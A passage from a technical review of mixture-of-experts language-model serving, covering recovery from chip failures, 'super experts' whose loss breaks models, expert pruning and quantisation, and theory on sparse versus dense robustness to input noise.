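The third option is to mask the missing experts, as described earlier, by setting their router scores to minus infinity just before the top-k choice. Masking is a deliberate routing flip, and it can remove a token's highest-scoring expert as easily as its eighth-highest.

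Li and colleagues timed recovery by spare copies, masking and reloading on DeepSeek V3 with 80 Huawei chips. Spare copies and masking each took about 10.2 seconds. Reloading took about 53 seconds, including 40.6 to replace the weights, and a restart took 83.1 seconds. All of these times relied on previously compiled code. Compiling the code for the smaller group from scratch took 12.9 minutes.

Masking is therefore no faster than using spare copies, but it needs no extra memory. In the three models that *MoEless* (2026) examines, experts take up 91.4% to 97.1% of each layer's weight memory, so a second copy of every expert would nearly double the total. An operator can also combine the methods by masking the lost experts while another chip loads them.

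### What DeepSeek V3 loses without its experts

Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy DeepSeek V3 loses on ten standard tests when between 1/64 and 1/2 of its experts are masked. They masked the same expert numbers in every MoE layer. In one version, they masked evenly spaced experts, such as every second expert when half were lost. In the other, they masked the experts the model used most on each test, counted over all layers together. The table shows some of the results as scores between 0 and 1.

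| Test | Intact | 1/32 lost, most used | 1/32 lost, evenly spaced | 1/8 lost, most used | 1/8 lost, evenly spaced | 1/2 lost, most used | 1/2 lost, evenly spaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Challenge | 0.647 | 0.656 | 0.648 | 0.652 | 0.630 | 0.524 | 0.548 |
| ARC Easy | 0.862 | 0.875 | 0.859 | 0.865 | 0.851 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| WinoGrande | 0.811 | 0.801 | 0.809 | 0.794 | 0.793 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
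| HellaSwag | 0.868 | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.741 | 0.815 |
| PIQA | 0.860 | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.828 | 0.845 | 0.751 | 0.827 |
| RACE | 0.447 | 0.444 | 0.447 | 0.460 | 0.438 | 0.433 | 0.429 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 0.348 | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.335 | 0.356 | 0.299 | 0.326 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.500 | 0.461 | 0.476 |
| GSM8K | 0.641 | 0.650 | 0.635 | 0.540 | 0.589 | 0.111 | 0.523 |
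| MMLU | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.843 | 0.803 | 0.823 | 0.584 | 0.791 |
| Average | 0.683 | 0.681 | 0.679 | 0.663 | 0.668 | 0.542 | 0.631 |

Losing 1/32 of the experts, as when one chip of 32 fails, lowered the average by less than half a point. This is a small drop for a fairly large disturbance. If tokens used all experts equally, about 23% of them would be routed to at least one missing expert in any given layer, and nearly every token would be routed to one somewhere in the network. The small drop fits the earlier finding that two engines can choose different experts for almost every token and still mostly agree on the output. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. Removing one chosen expert at one layer did not reliably do more harm than removing a matched control, perhaps because the model compensated.

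With 1/8 of the most-used experts gone, the average score fell by two points, but the score on the GSM8K maths problems fell by ten. As the share of lost experts rose from 1/16 to 1/2, the GSM8K score fell from 0.616 to 0.540, 0.318 and 0.111, while the score on the reading test RACE hardly changed.

Part of the difference probably comes from the format of the tests. GSM8K is the only one of the ten where the model has to write out a solution, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. The others offer a fixed set of answers, so a badly damaged model can still get some right by guessing (about half on WinoGrande and PIQA, which have two options per question). For an operator whose users mostly ask for code or long reasoning, the GSM8K row is more relevant than the average.

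Li and colleagues describe masking the most-used experts as a worst case, but a real failure could be worse. They rank experts by adding up the usage of each expert number over all layers. These numbers are arbitrary, so expert 17 in one layer has no special connection to expert 17 in another. The ranking therefore finds numbers that are fairly busy on average, and can miss an expert that is vital in a single layer. Masking the busiest experts in each layer separately would be a harsher test.

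In the evenly spaced tests, losing a quarter of the experts lowered the average to 0.641, and losing half lowered it only one point further. Which experts are lost may matter more than how many, especially if the failed chip holds a super expert, one of a handful whose removal wrecks the whole model. Li and colleagues tried only one evenly spaced set of each size, so their experiment can't show how much the damage varies from chip to chip.

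### Restoring every expert before resuming

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, reject masking because, they argue, a service that cannot reach every expert is no longer running the intended model. Their system, EEP, resumes only when every expert is available on some working chip.

Planned changes in size are easier to handle than failures. When vLLM shrinks a group on purpose, the departing chips first pass their experts to the chips that stay, which a dead chip can't do. Alroy and colleagues describe recovery from failures as a direction for vLLM that builds on this resizing. EEP finds the lost weights by trying three sources in order of speed:

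1. The chip that needs the expert may already hold a copy.
2. Another working chip may hold one, and sends it directly.
3. Otherwise the chip fetches the expert from a backup in the servers' ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than memory on the chips. For DeepSeek-V3, each of four servers keeps 167.5 GB of the model's weights for this purpose.

EEP also avoids recompiling when a chip fails or returns, because the compiled code looks up the working chips in a table that the system updates.

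Sun and colleagues killed one process in a running DeepSeek-V3 service. Service paused for 11 seconds, continued at reduced speed, and paused for another 8 seconds when the repaired chip rejoined. A full restart took 348 seconds. With up to 16 chips lost at once, the first pause stayed between about 6 and 11 seconds, while the second grew to 15 seconds. When nothing failed, the recovery system reduced throughput by at most 4.4%.

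LMSYS's *Elastic EP in SGLang* (2026) describes an earlier test of the same approach, in which DeepSeek V3.2 ran on 32 chips with 256 spare experts, enough for a second copy of each. With this redundancy, service resumed in 6.2 to 6.8 seconds whether 1 chip or 16 had failed, though throughput with 16 lost was about half that with 1 lost.

EEP can therefore restore the complete model about as fast as ReviveMoE can resume with experts missing, though the two ran on different hardware. On this evidence, masking is useful mainly when operators have no spare copies or backup, or as a stopgap during a slow reload. Masking 1/32 of the experts does little measurable harm on the ten tests, so the change to the model matters most to users who need consistent answers or whose work resembles GSM8K.

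### Recovering in under a second

*Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with TARRAGON* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) describes Tarragon, a system that runs attention and experts on separate chips and handles their failures differently. An expert stores nothing about earlier tokens, so if its chip fails, the attention chip can send the same vector to a copy on another chip. Tarragon keeps these copies, called shadow experts, loaded but idle.

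Attention chips are harder to replace because each one stores the KV cache, the attention data for every conversation it is handling. Tarragon continuously saves this data to a separate server, sending it when the network is quiet. After a failure, another chip loads the saved data and continues from the last token.

In tests on Mixtral 8x7B with 16 chips, output stalled for 0.3 seconds when an expert chip failed and 0.4 seconds when an attention chip failed. The comparison system stalled for about 64 seconds. Throughput without failures was within 2.8% of the comparison system's.

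Much of Tarragon's speed comes from having everything ready in advance, which takes less memory for Mixtral than for a larger model. Zhang and colleagues call the extra memory modest and give the size of one DeepSeek-R1 expert as about 2.5 GB. That figure must cover the expert's weights in all layers, since 256 experts of 2.5 GB each add up to roughly the size of the whole model. A shadow for every expert would need about 640 GB, the full memory of eight 80 GB chips.

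They also state that resending a token's vector produces identical results, but the experiments on batch size showed that the rounding can differ if the copy processes the token in a different batch.

Expert-as-a-Service (Liu et al.) takes a similar approach, turning groups of experts into independent servers with copies. The table compares the four systems. Their restart times were measured on different hardware and software, so it's safer to compare the pauses than the speed-ups.

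| System | Interruption when one chip fails | Restart it replaces | Tested on | Answers in progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReviveMoE | 10 s, or about 53 s if it reloads weights | 83 s | DeepSeek V3, 80 chips | Another chip recomputes the attention data |
| EEP | 11 s, then 8 s when the chip returns | 348 s | DeepSeek-V3, 32 chips generating text | Fail, and the user must retry |
| Expert-as-a-Service | Throughput falls by under 2% | Whole group of 64 | DeepSeek-R1, 64 chips generating text | Continue, unless an attention chip fails |
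| Tarragon | 0.3 to 0.4 s | About 64 s | Mixtral 8x7B, 16 chips | Continue from saved attention data |

All four systems are designed for chips that stop or drop off the network. Li and colleagues note that one slow chip can delay an entire MoE model, and ReviveMoE doesn't yet detect slow chips. Sun and colleagues exclude silent data corruption, where a chip keeps running but returns wrong numbers. Under expert parallelism, those errors would enter the output of every token sent to that chip's experts.

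### A dense model split over chips

Operators usually divide a large dense model by tensor parallelism, in which each chip holds a slice of every matrix. *AnchorTP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1,024 matrix rows split across four chips. If one chip fails, 256 rows are lost. Every token needs all the rows, and a dense model has no router to choose others, so the model stops until the software has reloaded the missing rows. An MoE model split this way stops for the same reason.

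AnchorTP keeps the surviving slices in memory, reloads only the missing rows and redistributes the matrix over the remaining chips. Xu and colleagues report that Qwen3-30B-A3B resumed answering after about 4.5 seconds, compared with 48 for a full reload, and the larger Mixtral 8x22B after 19 seconds, compared with 196. A full reload takes longer for an MoE model than for a dense model with the same number of active parameters, because the MoE model has several times as many weights to load.

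An operator can also limit the damage from a failure by running an MoE model in small independent groups of chips, as is common for dense models. Liu and colleagues served DeepSeek-R1 on 64 chips in two ways and disabled ten chips, one at a time. With expert parallelism over all 64, each failure stopped the whole service. With four complete copies of the model, each split over 16 chips by tensor parallelism, a failure stopped only a quarter of it. The four copies left less memory for conversations, and throughput was substantially lower than with expert parallelism.

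## The few experts a model cannot lose

A chip failure could do far more damage if the chip held a super expert. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. When they removed three super experts from the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit.

### How to find one

Su and colleagues were looking for the origin of massive activations, a known oddity of transformers in which a few coordinates of a token's vector grow up to 100,000 times larger than the others. To see whether particular experts cause them, they ran text through several MoE models and recorded the largest number that each expert ever output. Write $a_{l,e}$ for that number, for expert $e$ in layer $l$. A super expert passes three tests:

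$$a_{l,e} > P_{99.5}, \qquad a_{l,e} > \frac{a_{\max}}{10}, \qquad l \in L$$

Here $P_{99.5}$ is the value that 99.5% of the experts stay below, $a_{\max}$ is the largest output of any expert, and $L$ is the set of layers where massive activations form. The third test excludes experts in the last layers, which can also produce extreme outputs but don't matter much. Removing three such experts from Qwen3 raised its perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

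| Model | Super experts | All experts | Layers that hold them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 6,144 | 1–3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15,677 | 8–35 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 1,782 | 3–4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 256 | 1 |

(The totals for the two DeepSeek models are slightly too high, because they also count experts in the first few layers, which are dense.)

In Qwen3, the three super experts are clearly separated from the rest, with largest outputs of 744, 540 and 430. The next expert reached only 63.5, below the cut-off of 74.4. The separation is less clear in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek V3. Its largest output was 616, which puts the cut-off at 61.6, and the tenth expert only just passed with 67. Su and colleagues varied the thresholds for the other three models and got the same counts each time, but they didn't repeat the check on R1.

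The same experts appeared whether the input was English, Chinese, maths or code. They also stayed the same between the base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral.

### From one large number to a broken model

The damage comes through the attention part of each block. In Qwen3 it works like this:

1. The router gives the super experts very high scores for the first token of a text. For later tokens, its scores are spread much more evenly.
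2. The last matrix inside each super expert contains an unusually large weight. In all three experts that weight feeds the same coordinate of the token's vector, number 940, so the output there is enormous.
3. The spike stays in the token's running vector. Expert 68 in layer 1 starts it, experts 92 and 82 in the next two layers enlarge it, and it persists through nearly all the later layers.
4. In the attention part, each token divides 100% of its attention between itself and the tokens before it. The spike makes the first token a good match for almost every other token, so it attracts most of the attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.
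5. The spike also shrinks what the first token passes on, because each block rescales a token's vector before using it and one huge coordinate leaves little room for the rest. Attending to the sink therefore adds almost nothing.

The sink is useful because the weights an attention head (one of the parallel units that do this matching) assigns must add up to 100%, even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. Suppose a head puts 90% on the sink and 10% on the rest of the text. If the sink vanishes, the rest of the text gets 100% and enters the token's vector at ten times its usual strength. Something similar then happens in many heads and in nearly every layer.

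When Su and colleagues removed Qwen3's three super experts, the first token lost around 90% or more of its attention. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) tested the chain more narrowly by deleting only the coordinate of expert 68's output that carries the spike, and only for the first three tokens. The sink lost two thirds of its attention from layer 3 on, while a random change of the same size had much less effect.

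Dense models have the same weak point. Deleting four weights from the dense Llama-3.2-1B made it produce repetitive nonsense. Su and colleagues also found that the internal features most closely tied to those weights respond to the marker that ends a text, and suggest that a model without super experts can't detect when a text should end. This is a plausible explanation for the repetition, but the evidence comes from one small dense model. In an MoE model, however, the weak point sits in a few separate experts, which an operator can lose or delete while the rest of the model keeps running.

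### Removing super experts and random ones

To measure the damage, Su and colleagues skipped the super experts whenever the router chose them, without replacing them. As a control, they removed the same number of experts at random. The first three rows of the table give average scores on nine standard tests, mostly multiple choice. The last two give average scores on hard science questions, competition maths and programming, which the models answered after long reasoning.

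| Model | Intact | Super experts removed | Same number removed at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 69.37 | 4.02 | 69.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.53 |

Drawing the random experts from the same layers as the super experts gave almost the same results, so the layers don't explain the difference.

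In the two Qwen3 rows, the loss depends heavily on the test. With the same three experts removed, the model kept more than three quarters of its score on short tests and almost none on long ones. Among the short tests, the loss ranged from 3 points on ARC-Easy (easy science questions) to 47 on GSM8K, again the one that needs a written solution.

Perplexity can also understate the damage. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, although the model could no longer solve any problem from the AIME competition.

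### Models that don't need them

Su and colleagues report that super experts were consistently present in the models they examined. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, applied the same procedure to OLMoE and Moonlight but found none. OLMoE's token vectors are about 100 times smaller than DeepSeek-V2-Lite's, so the team also tried a version of the test that ignores scale. This version flagged one expert, but removing it lowered the score by 0.17 points, which is within the noise.

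OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has two super experts, with outputs of about 43,000 and 54,000, but it works about as well without them. When Aleksandrov and colleagues had it label abusive online comments, removing both experts changed its score from about 0.63 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each attention head in gpt-oss has a built-in option to attend to nothing, which probably serves the same purpose as a sink.

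Qwen3 can also work without its super experts if something else compensates. Aleksandrov and colleagues trained sets of extra vectors that feed into every attention layer, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. One set suppressed both the spike and the sink. With it, the model scored as well as it did with a comparable set that kept a super expert, and its score barely fell when they then removed the super experts.

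Developers can address this during pretraining. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the makers of LongCat-Flash, an MoE model, added pretraining penalties to suppress massive activations and attention sinks.

### The chance that a failed chip holds one

Suppose a chip stores a fraction $f$ of every layer's experts, and the software has spread $n$ super experts over the chips at random, with no spare copies. The chance that the chip holds at least one of them is

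$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

For DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts, that is about 15% if the chip holds 1/64 of each layer, and about 27% if it holds 1/32.

Those figures are too high for a real failure because five of the ten are shared experts. Every token needs the shared experts, so operators generally keep several copies of them, and a single chip is unlikely to hold the only copy. The other five are routed experts, and with $n = 5$ the chance falls to about 8% at 1/64 and 15% at 1/32.

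The real placement may not be random either. The five routed super experts are number 24 in layer 8, 190 in layer 12, 64 in layer 13, 202 in layer 14 and 64 in layer 33. If each of 32 chips stored the same eight consecutive expert numbers in every layer, the two experts numbered 64 would share a chip. Four of the 32 chips, or 12.5%, would then hold a super expert.

At the failure rates given earlier, a group of 32 chips would lose a chip between about 4 and 35 times a year. Each loss has a 15% chance of removing a routed super expert, so this would happen between roughly once every two years and five times a year.

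### Why DeepSeek V3 survived losing half its experts

DeepSeek V3 lost less than half a point when the ReviveMoE team at Huawei masked 1/32 of its experts, and only about five points when they masked every second one, so these odds may be less alarming than the R1 results make them look.

V3 probably lost all five of its routed super experts in the half-loss test. Li and colleagues removed every even-numbered expert, and all five of R1's routed super experts have even numbers. None of these papers profiles V3 itself, but it shares a base model with R1, and fine-tuning didn't change the super experts in the three families that Su and colleagues compared. If the smaller evenly spaced masks also started at expert 0, each of them removed both super experts numbered 64.

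V3 may have survived because the removal was partial. Li and colleagues masked router scores, which shared experts don't have, so the five shared super experts kept running. If those experts produce R1's two largest outputs (616 and 536, with the third at 171), most of the spike would have remained.

Results on Qwen3 fit this idea. For the comment-labelling task, Aleksandrov and colleagues used eight versions of the model, each adapted to the task in a different way or left unchanged. From each version they removed the least used half of the experts in every layer, and then the least used three quarters. The 16 resulting cases differ in how many of the three super experts were removed.

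| Super experts lost | Cases | Cases with no readable answers at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 5 | 0 |
| Two | 6 | 2 |
| All three | 5 | 5 |

Both collapses in the middle row come from the same adapted version. Readable answers weren't always good, and the cases that lost more super experts often lost more ordinary experts too. But when Aleksandrov and colleagues put the super experts back in two of the collapsed cases and removed the same number of other experts instead, the scores recovered to 0.80 and 0.77, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 for the unpruned versions.

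The tests were also short. The two Qwen3 rows above support this explanation, since the same removal did far more harm on long reasoning. Ali and colleagues found the same pattern with pruning that instead replaces a quarter of the experts with their average outputs. Their models kept 92–97% of their multiple-choice accuracy but only 5–65% of their GSM8K score and at most 17% of their programming score. But short tests can't fully explain V3's results, because it scored 0.523 on GSM8K with every second expert removed, down from 0.641, while Qwen3 lost more than half its GSM8K score with only three experts missing.

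A third difference is that Li and colleagues sent each token to its next-best expert, whereas Su and colleagues skipped the missing expert without replacing it. Ali and colleagues tested replacement on DeepSeek-V2-Lite by masking its two super experts and letting the next-best experts take over. The average score on nine multiple-choice tests was 57.97, compared with 66.83 when they masked two ordinary experts from the same layers. The MMLU score fell by 2.5 points, compared with 13 when Su and colleagues skipped the same two experts, though this comparison is rough because the two teams' set-ups differ. Replacement seems to reduce the damage from losing a super expert but not eliminate it.

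There is evidence for all three explanations, but none of it comes from V3. One test would be to mask only the five routed super experts in R1, with replacement, and run the long reasoning tests. If R1 still solved AIME problems, the mechanism would depend on the shared experts, and a single chip failure would be much less worrying.

### Why most single losses are mild

Most experts aren't super experts, and in *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) offer a reason why losing an ordinary one usually has little effect. For each of several hundred experts, they collected the 20 passages on which it contributed most to its layer's output, and asked a language model to describe in one sentence what the expert does. A second model then tried to use the description to distinguish passages that activated the expert from passages that activated others. Most descriptions scored above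 0.8 out of 1.

The descriptions were narrow. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use, and another completes chemical names such as glutamine. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. The narrowness also appeared without labels when Herbst and colleagues sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into groups. The words that late-layer experts promoted were far more distinctive across 5,000 fine groups than across 10 broad ones. This refines the finding from Mixtral, whose routing hardly depended on subject. An expert may work mostly in one subject, but it does a small, specific job there.

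Herbst and colleagues then wrote new test sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. An expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word on sentences written to suit it, while the router skipped it 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts. The evidence is the contrast between the two sets of sentences, not the 80% alone, because OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts and so skips an average expert on 87.5% of tokens anyway.

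If experts are this specialised, losing one affects only the text that needs its particular job, and the next-best expert may do that job passably. The average score over many tests would hardly change, but an average can hide a serious loss in one area. For example, pruning gpt-oss-20b damaged its performance in science but not in maths.

Some important experts don't have large outputs. Ali and colleagues compared two ways of pruning half of OLMoE's experts that differed on only 28 to 32 of them. One version scored 2.6 to 4.3 points lower than the other on MMLU, falling to about the level of guessing, though their averages over nine tests were similar. The experts responsible had outputs of ordinary size, so the test for super experts would have missed them. Refusal behaviour can also depend on a small share of a model's experts.

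### Pruning, quantisation and spare copies

Traffic is a poor guide to which experts a model can spare. A super expert in Qwen3 does its critical work on the first token of a text, so it can be essential even if it receives few tokens. In the comment-labelling task, the three super experts received between 0.1 and 1.3 times an equal share of tokens, and each of the 16 traffic-based masks removed at least one of them.

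Ali and colleagues pruned half the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, choosing them either by traffic alone or by traffic multiplied by how much each expert's output varies. The model scored about 55% on the nine tests with the first method and about 61% with the second. Restoring a single super expert to the traffic-pruned model recovered 83–91% of the difference. A team pruning a model should therefore find its super experts first and exempt them, then test the pruned model on tasks with long written answers.

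Quantisation is gentler than removing experts because it keeps a coarser copy of each one. When Ali and colleagues reduced DeepSeek-V2-Lite's weights from 16 bits to 4, its average score fell only from 67.15 to 66.68, so its super experts must still have worked. At 2 bits the score fell to 41.10, about what guessing would give. But neither they nor Su and colleagues quantised the super experts alone. Some methods save memory by giving less important experts fewer bits. If they judge importance by how many tokens an expert receives, they could give the super experts too few bits.

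Rounding the outputs as well as the weights raises another problem when all the experts share one scale. If Qwen3's expert outputs were stored in 8 bits on a scale reaching 744 in both directions, the steps would be about 5.9 apart. Nearly all the experts never output anything above 7.3, so almost all their outputs would round to zero or to a single step. Separate scales for different experts avoid this.

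Choosing which experts to copy by traffic can likewise leave a super expert without a spare, though a copy would take very little memory. One DeepSeek-R1 expert takes about 43 MB per layer, based on the Tarragon paper's figure of 2.5 GB for the same expert across all layers. A second copy of all five routed super experts would need roughly 0.2 GB, on chips that have 64 or 80 GB each.

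## Noise in the input: when sparsity helps and when it hurts

When a token skips an expert, it loses any help that expert would give but also avoids any noise it would add. Sun and colleagues, whose comparison of sparse and dense models of equal total size appears earlier, built a theory of feature noise on this idea and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Feature noise means random errors in the numbers a layer receives, either from a corrupted input or from earlier layers.

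### The sparse and dense errors

The theory replaces the neural network with a simpler predictor, a weighted sum of features. The features are divided into $k$ blocks. Each input uses one block, and the features in the other blocks are zero. For example, a chemistry text might use one block and a poem another. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the features in the active block. The predictor receives only noisy features, with a random error of variance $\sigma^2$ added to each one, including those that should be zero.

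The dense estimator has one weight for every feature and sums all the weighted features. The sparse estimator has a separate expert for each block of features, and each expert uses only its own block. Both have the same total number of weights, not counting the router, and the router always picks the right expert.

Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that belong to block $i$, $\beta_i$ the true weights for that block and $\Sigma_i$ the covariance matrix of its clean features. With the best possible weights, the average squared errors are

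$$R_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \sigma^2 \beta_i^\top \Sigma_i (\Sigma_i + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \beta_i$$

$$R_{\text{dense}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \sigma^2 \beta_i^\top \Sigma_i (p_i \Sigma_i + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \beta_i$$

The formulas differ only in the $p_i$ inside the brackets. Since $p_i$ is at most 1, the dense bracket is never larger than the sparse one, so its inverse is never smaller. The sparse error is therefore never larger than the dense error.

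Suppose there are four equally likely experts with one feature each, a signal variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.25 and true weights of 1. The sparse error is 0.25 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.2. The dense error is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| | Sparse | Dense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best weight on each feature | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Error from underweighting the signal | 0.04 | 0.25 |
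| Error from noise | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The dense estimator always adds up four noisy features, three of which carry no signal. Its weights are smaller to limit the noise, so it also loses more of the signal.

Unlike this estimator, a real dense network is nonlinear, so it can learn to ignore idle features. Sun and colleagues compared two-layer nonlinear networks on artificial data, and the MoE model beat the dense one by only 1.3 to 2.5 points of accuracy under noise, even though they specified which expert it should use.

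Their evidence that real features form blocks also comes from a dense model, Llama 2 7B. They set its smallest activations to zero, grouped the features into 20 blocks and sorted each token into the block where its activations were strongest. The sorted data showed a rough block pattern, but sorting tokens this way would produce some of that pattern even in random data. If the pattern is real, a dense network may already do part of the filtering that the theory credits to experts.

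### More noise than in training

Inputs may be noisier in use than in training. In the example, each extra unit of noise variance increases the error by the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 × 0.5² = 1 for the dense estimator and 0.8² = 0.64 for the sparse one. If the noise variance rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the dense error reaches 1.0, no better than always answering zero, and the sparse error reaches 0.52.

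According to Sun and colleagues, the advantage persists under extra noise if the signal variance in every direction is more than four times the training noise. The example just misses this condition, since its smallest signal variance is exactly four times the training noise. It still keeps its advantage because the condition is stricter than necessary for four experts.

The condition isn't strict enough when there are many experts. For $n$ equally likely experts, the formulas imply that the sparse error grows more slowly than the dense error only if the signal variance is more than $\sqrt{n}$ times the noise variance, which is a ratio of 2 for four experts and 8 for 64. This probably matters little, because the dense estimator can become more accurate than the sparse one only at noise levels where both do worse than always answering zero.

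### When the router picks the wrong expert

All of this assumes a perfect router, but another theorem in the same paper drops that assumption for one kind of disturbance. The input belongs to expert $i$, but the disturbance also activates the features of block $j$, at $\eta > 1$ times their normal strength. The router then picks expert $j$, which doesn't use the block $i$ features that determine the answer. Block $j$ also introduces error into the dense estimator, but that estimator still uses block $i$.

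With $\eta = 2$ in the four-expert example, the sparse error is about 3.7 and the dense error is 1.5. If more than about 12% of inputs had this disturbance and the rest were normal, the dense estimator would have the lower average error. These figures are calculated from the set-up because the printed formulas leave out the variance of the correct answer. Sun and colleagues reach a similar general conclusion, that specialised experts excel when routing is correct and can do harm when it fails.

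They also prove that a simple classifier can learn to route nearly as well as the best possible router, but even that router may often be wrong. In the four-expert example, it must pick the feature with the largest reading, which is the right one only about 57% of the time. The sparse error then rises from 0.2 to about 0.45, not far below the dense error of 0.5. Routing is easier when each expert has more features. With ten features per expert instead of one, the best router would be right about 98% of the time.

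So the theory's prediction depends on how cleanly separated the features are in a real model. Li and Wicker's noise test on Granite suggests that the separation isn't very clean, because noise much weaker relative to the signal than in the four-expert example changed several of the chosen experts in sensitive layers.

Routing to the wrong experts lowers accuracy in a real language model when it happens in enough layers. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) reports the effect of shuffling the router's scores among the experts in versions of OLMoE made by merging models. On 256 science questions, shuffling one layer had no significant effect. Shuffling four layers lowered accuracy by 12.5 to 14.8 points, and shuffling all 16 lowered it by 26.6 to 32.8. Shuffling is much harsher than an ordinary flip, as was the forced-misrouting probe described earlier.

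### Tests on language models

Sun and colleagues tested the theory on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained here on the internal activations of T5-small, an older and fairly small language model. To build an MoE probe, they grouped related activations into experts, trained one classifier per expert, and trained a router to predict which expert would do best on each input. They compared it with three dense probes that use regularisation, a training penalty on large weights, because regularisation alone might explain any gain in robustness.

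The probes were trained on clean activations and tested with strong random noise. The table gives the drop in performance, in percent, so lower is better.

| Test | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic Net | MoE probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 10.78 | 12.27 | 10.55 | 8.60 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 10.25 | 12.39 | 12.19 | 7.67 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 11.61 | 10.45 | 9.31 | 7.98 |
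| AG News (topic of a news story) | 5.19 | 5.98 | 3.92 | 7.75 |

The MoE probe lost the least on three of the four tests. On the fourth, AG News, it lost the most, nearly twice as much as the best dense probe.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with a table in the paper's appendix, which covers the same tests at the same noise level. There the Lasso probe loses 31.7 points on AG News, six times as much as above, while the MoE probes lose only 25.8 to 26.9. Which probe holds up better on AG News therefore depends on the table. According to the appendix, the MoE results are the best from a search over regularisation strengths, which would favour the MoE probe if the search used the test results.

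The same probes were also tested on corrupted text. The MoE probes had their clearest advantage on CoLA, where swapping two pairs of neighbouring words lowered their scores by 10.7 to 17.6 points and the Lasso probe's by 23.4. But swapping words in a grammatical sentence often makes it ungrammatical, so the original label is no longer correct. A probe that keeps its score may not be detecting the change. On MNLI, typing errors lowered the scores of both kinds of probe by about nine points.

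Sun and colleagues ran a better-matched test on the larger T5-base model. They converted the dense model into a sparse one by clustering the units of its feed-forward layers into 96 experts, so the two versions share the same training and total parameters. They tested both on SST-2 with one or two word swaps per sentence, and separately with a typing error in each of two words, repeating each test with 100 random seeds.

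With 40 of its 96 experts running, the sparse version lost less accuracy than the dense one on text with word swaps or typing errors, and it was also more accurate on that text. This is perhaps the paper's best evidence on language models, though it comes from one old model and one two-way classification task. Current MoE models are also much sparser, often running under 10% of their experts.

Comparing a dense model with a sparse one converted from it avoids differences in size and training, either of which could easily explain a gap between separately trained models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that a 10% rate of typing errors lowered the scores of small models in Google's Gemma family by 9.9% but those of large ones by only 3.7%. According to *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*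 (2026), typing errors hurt the dense Qwen2-7B nearly nine times as much as the equally large Qwen2.5-7B.

### Noisy images

The largest gain in the paper is in image recognition. Sun and colleagues compared a dense vision transformer, ViT-L, with a sparse one, V-MoE-B, on photographs with added random noise. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes each patch the way a language model processes a token. The table shows accuracy in percent.

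| Model | Clean images | Light noise | Medium noise | Heavy noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense ViT-L | 84.33 | 80.65 | 74.19 | 46.57 |
| Sparse V-MoE-B | 84.82 | 82.35 | 77.91 | 59.65 |
| Difference | 0.49 | 1.70 | 3.72 | 13.08 |

The two models score almost the same on clean images, so their clean-image scores don't explain the 13-point gap under heavy noise. But the dense model received images 224 pixels wide, or 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, while the sparse model received images 384 pixels wide, or 576 patches. Having more pixels helps a model average out random noise, so resolution alone might explain much of the gap.

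The models also differ in size. Sun and colleagues stress that V-MoE-B uses only 37% as many active parameters as the dense model (114 million against 307 million), but it applies them to almost three times as many patches. Multiplying active parameters by patches gives about 66 billion for the sparse model and 60 billion for the dense one, so the saving disappears. The theory requires models with equal total parameters, which these do not have. A fair test would run both models at the same resolution and add a dense model with as many total parameters as V-MoE-B.

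### How fast the output can change

Older theory deals with worst-case disturbances rather than random ones. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) studies the Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Earlier theory had shown that a model that fits its training data exactly needs many parameters to have a small Lipschitz constant. MoE models can add parameters, and so perhaps robustness, with little extra computation.

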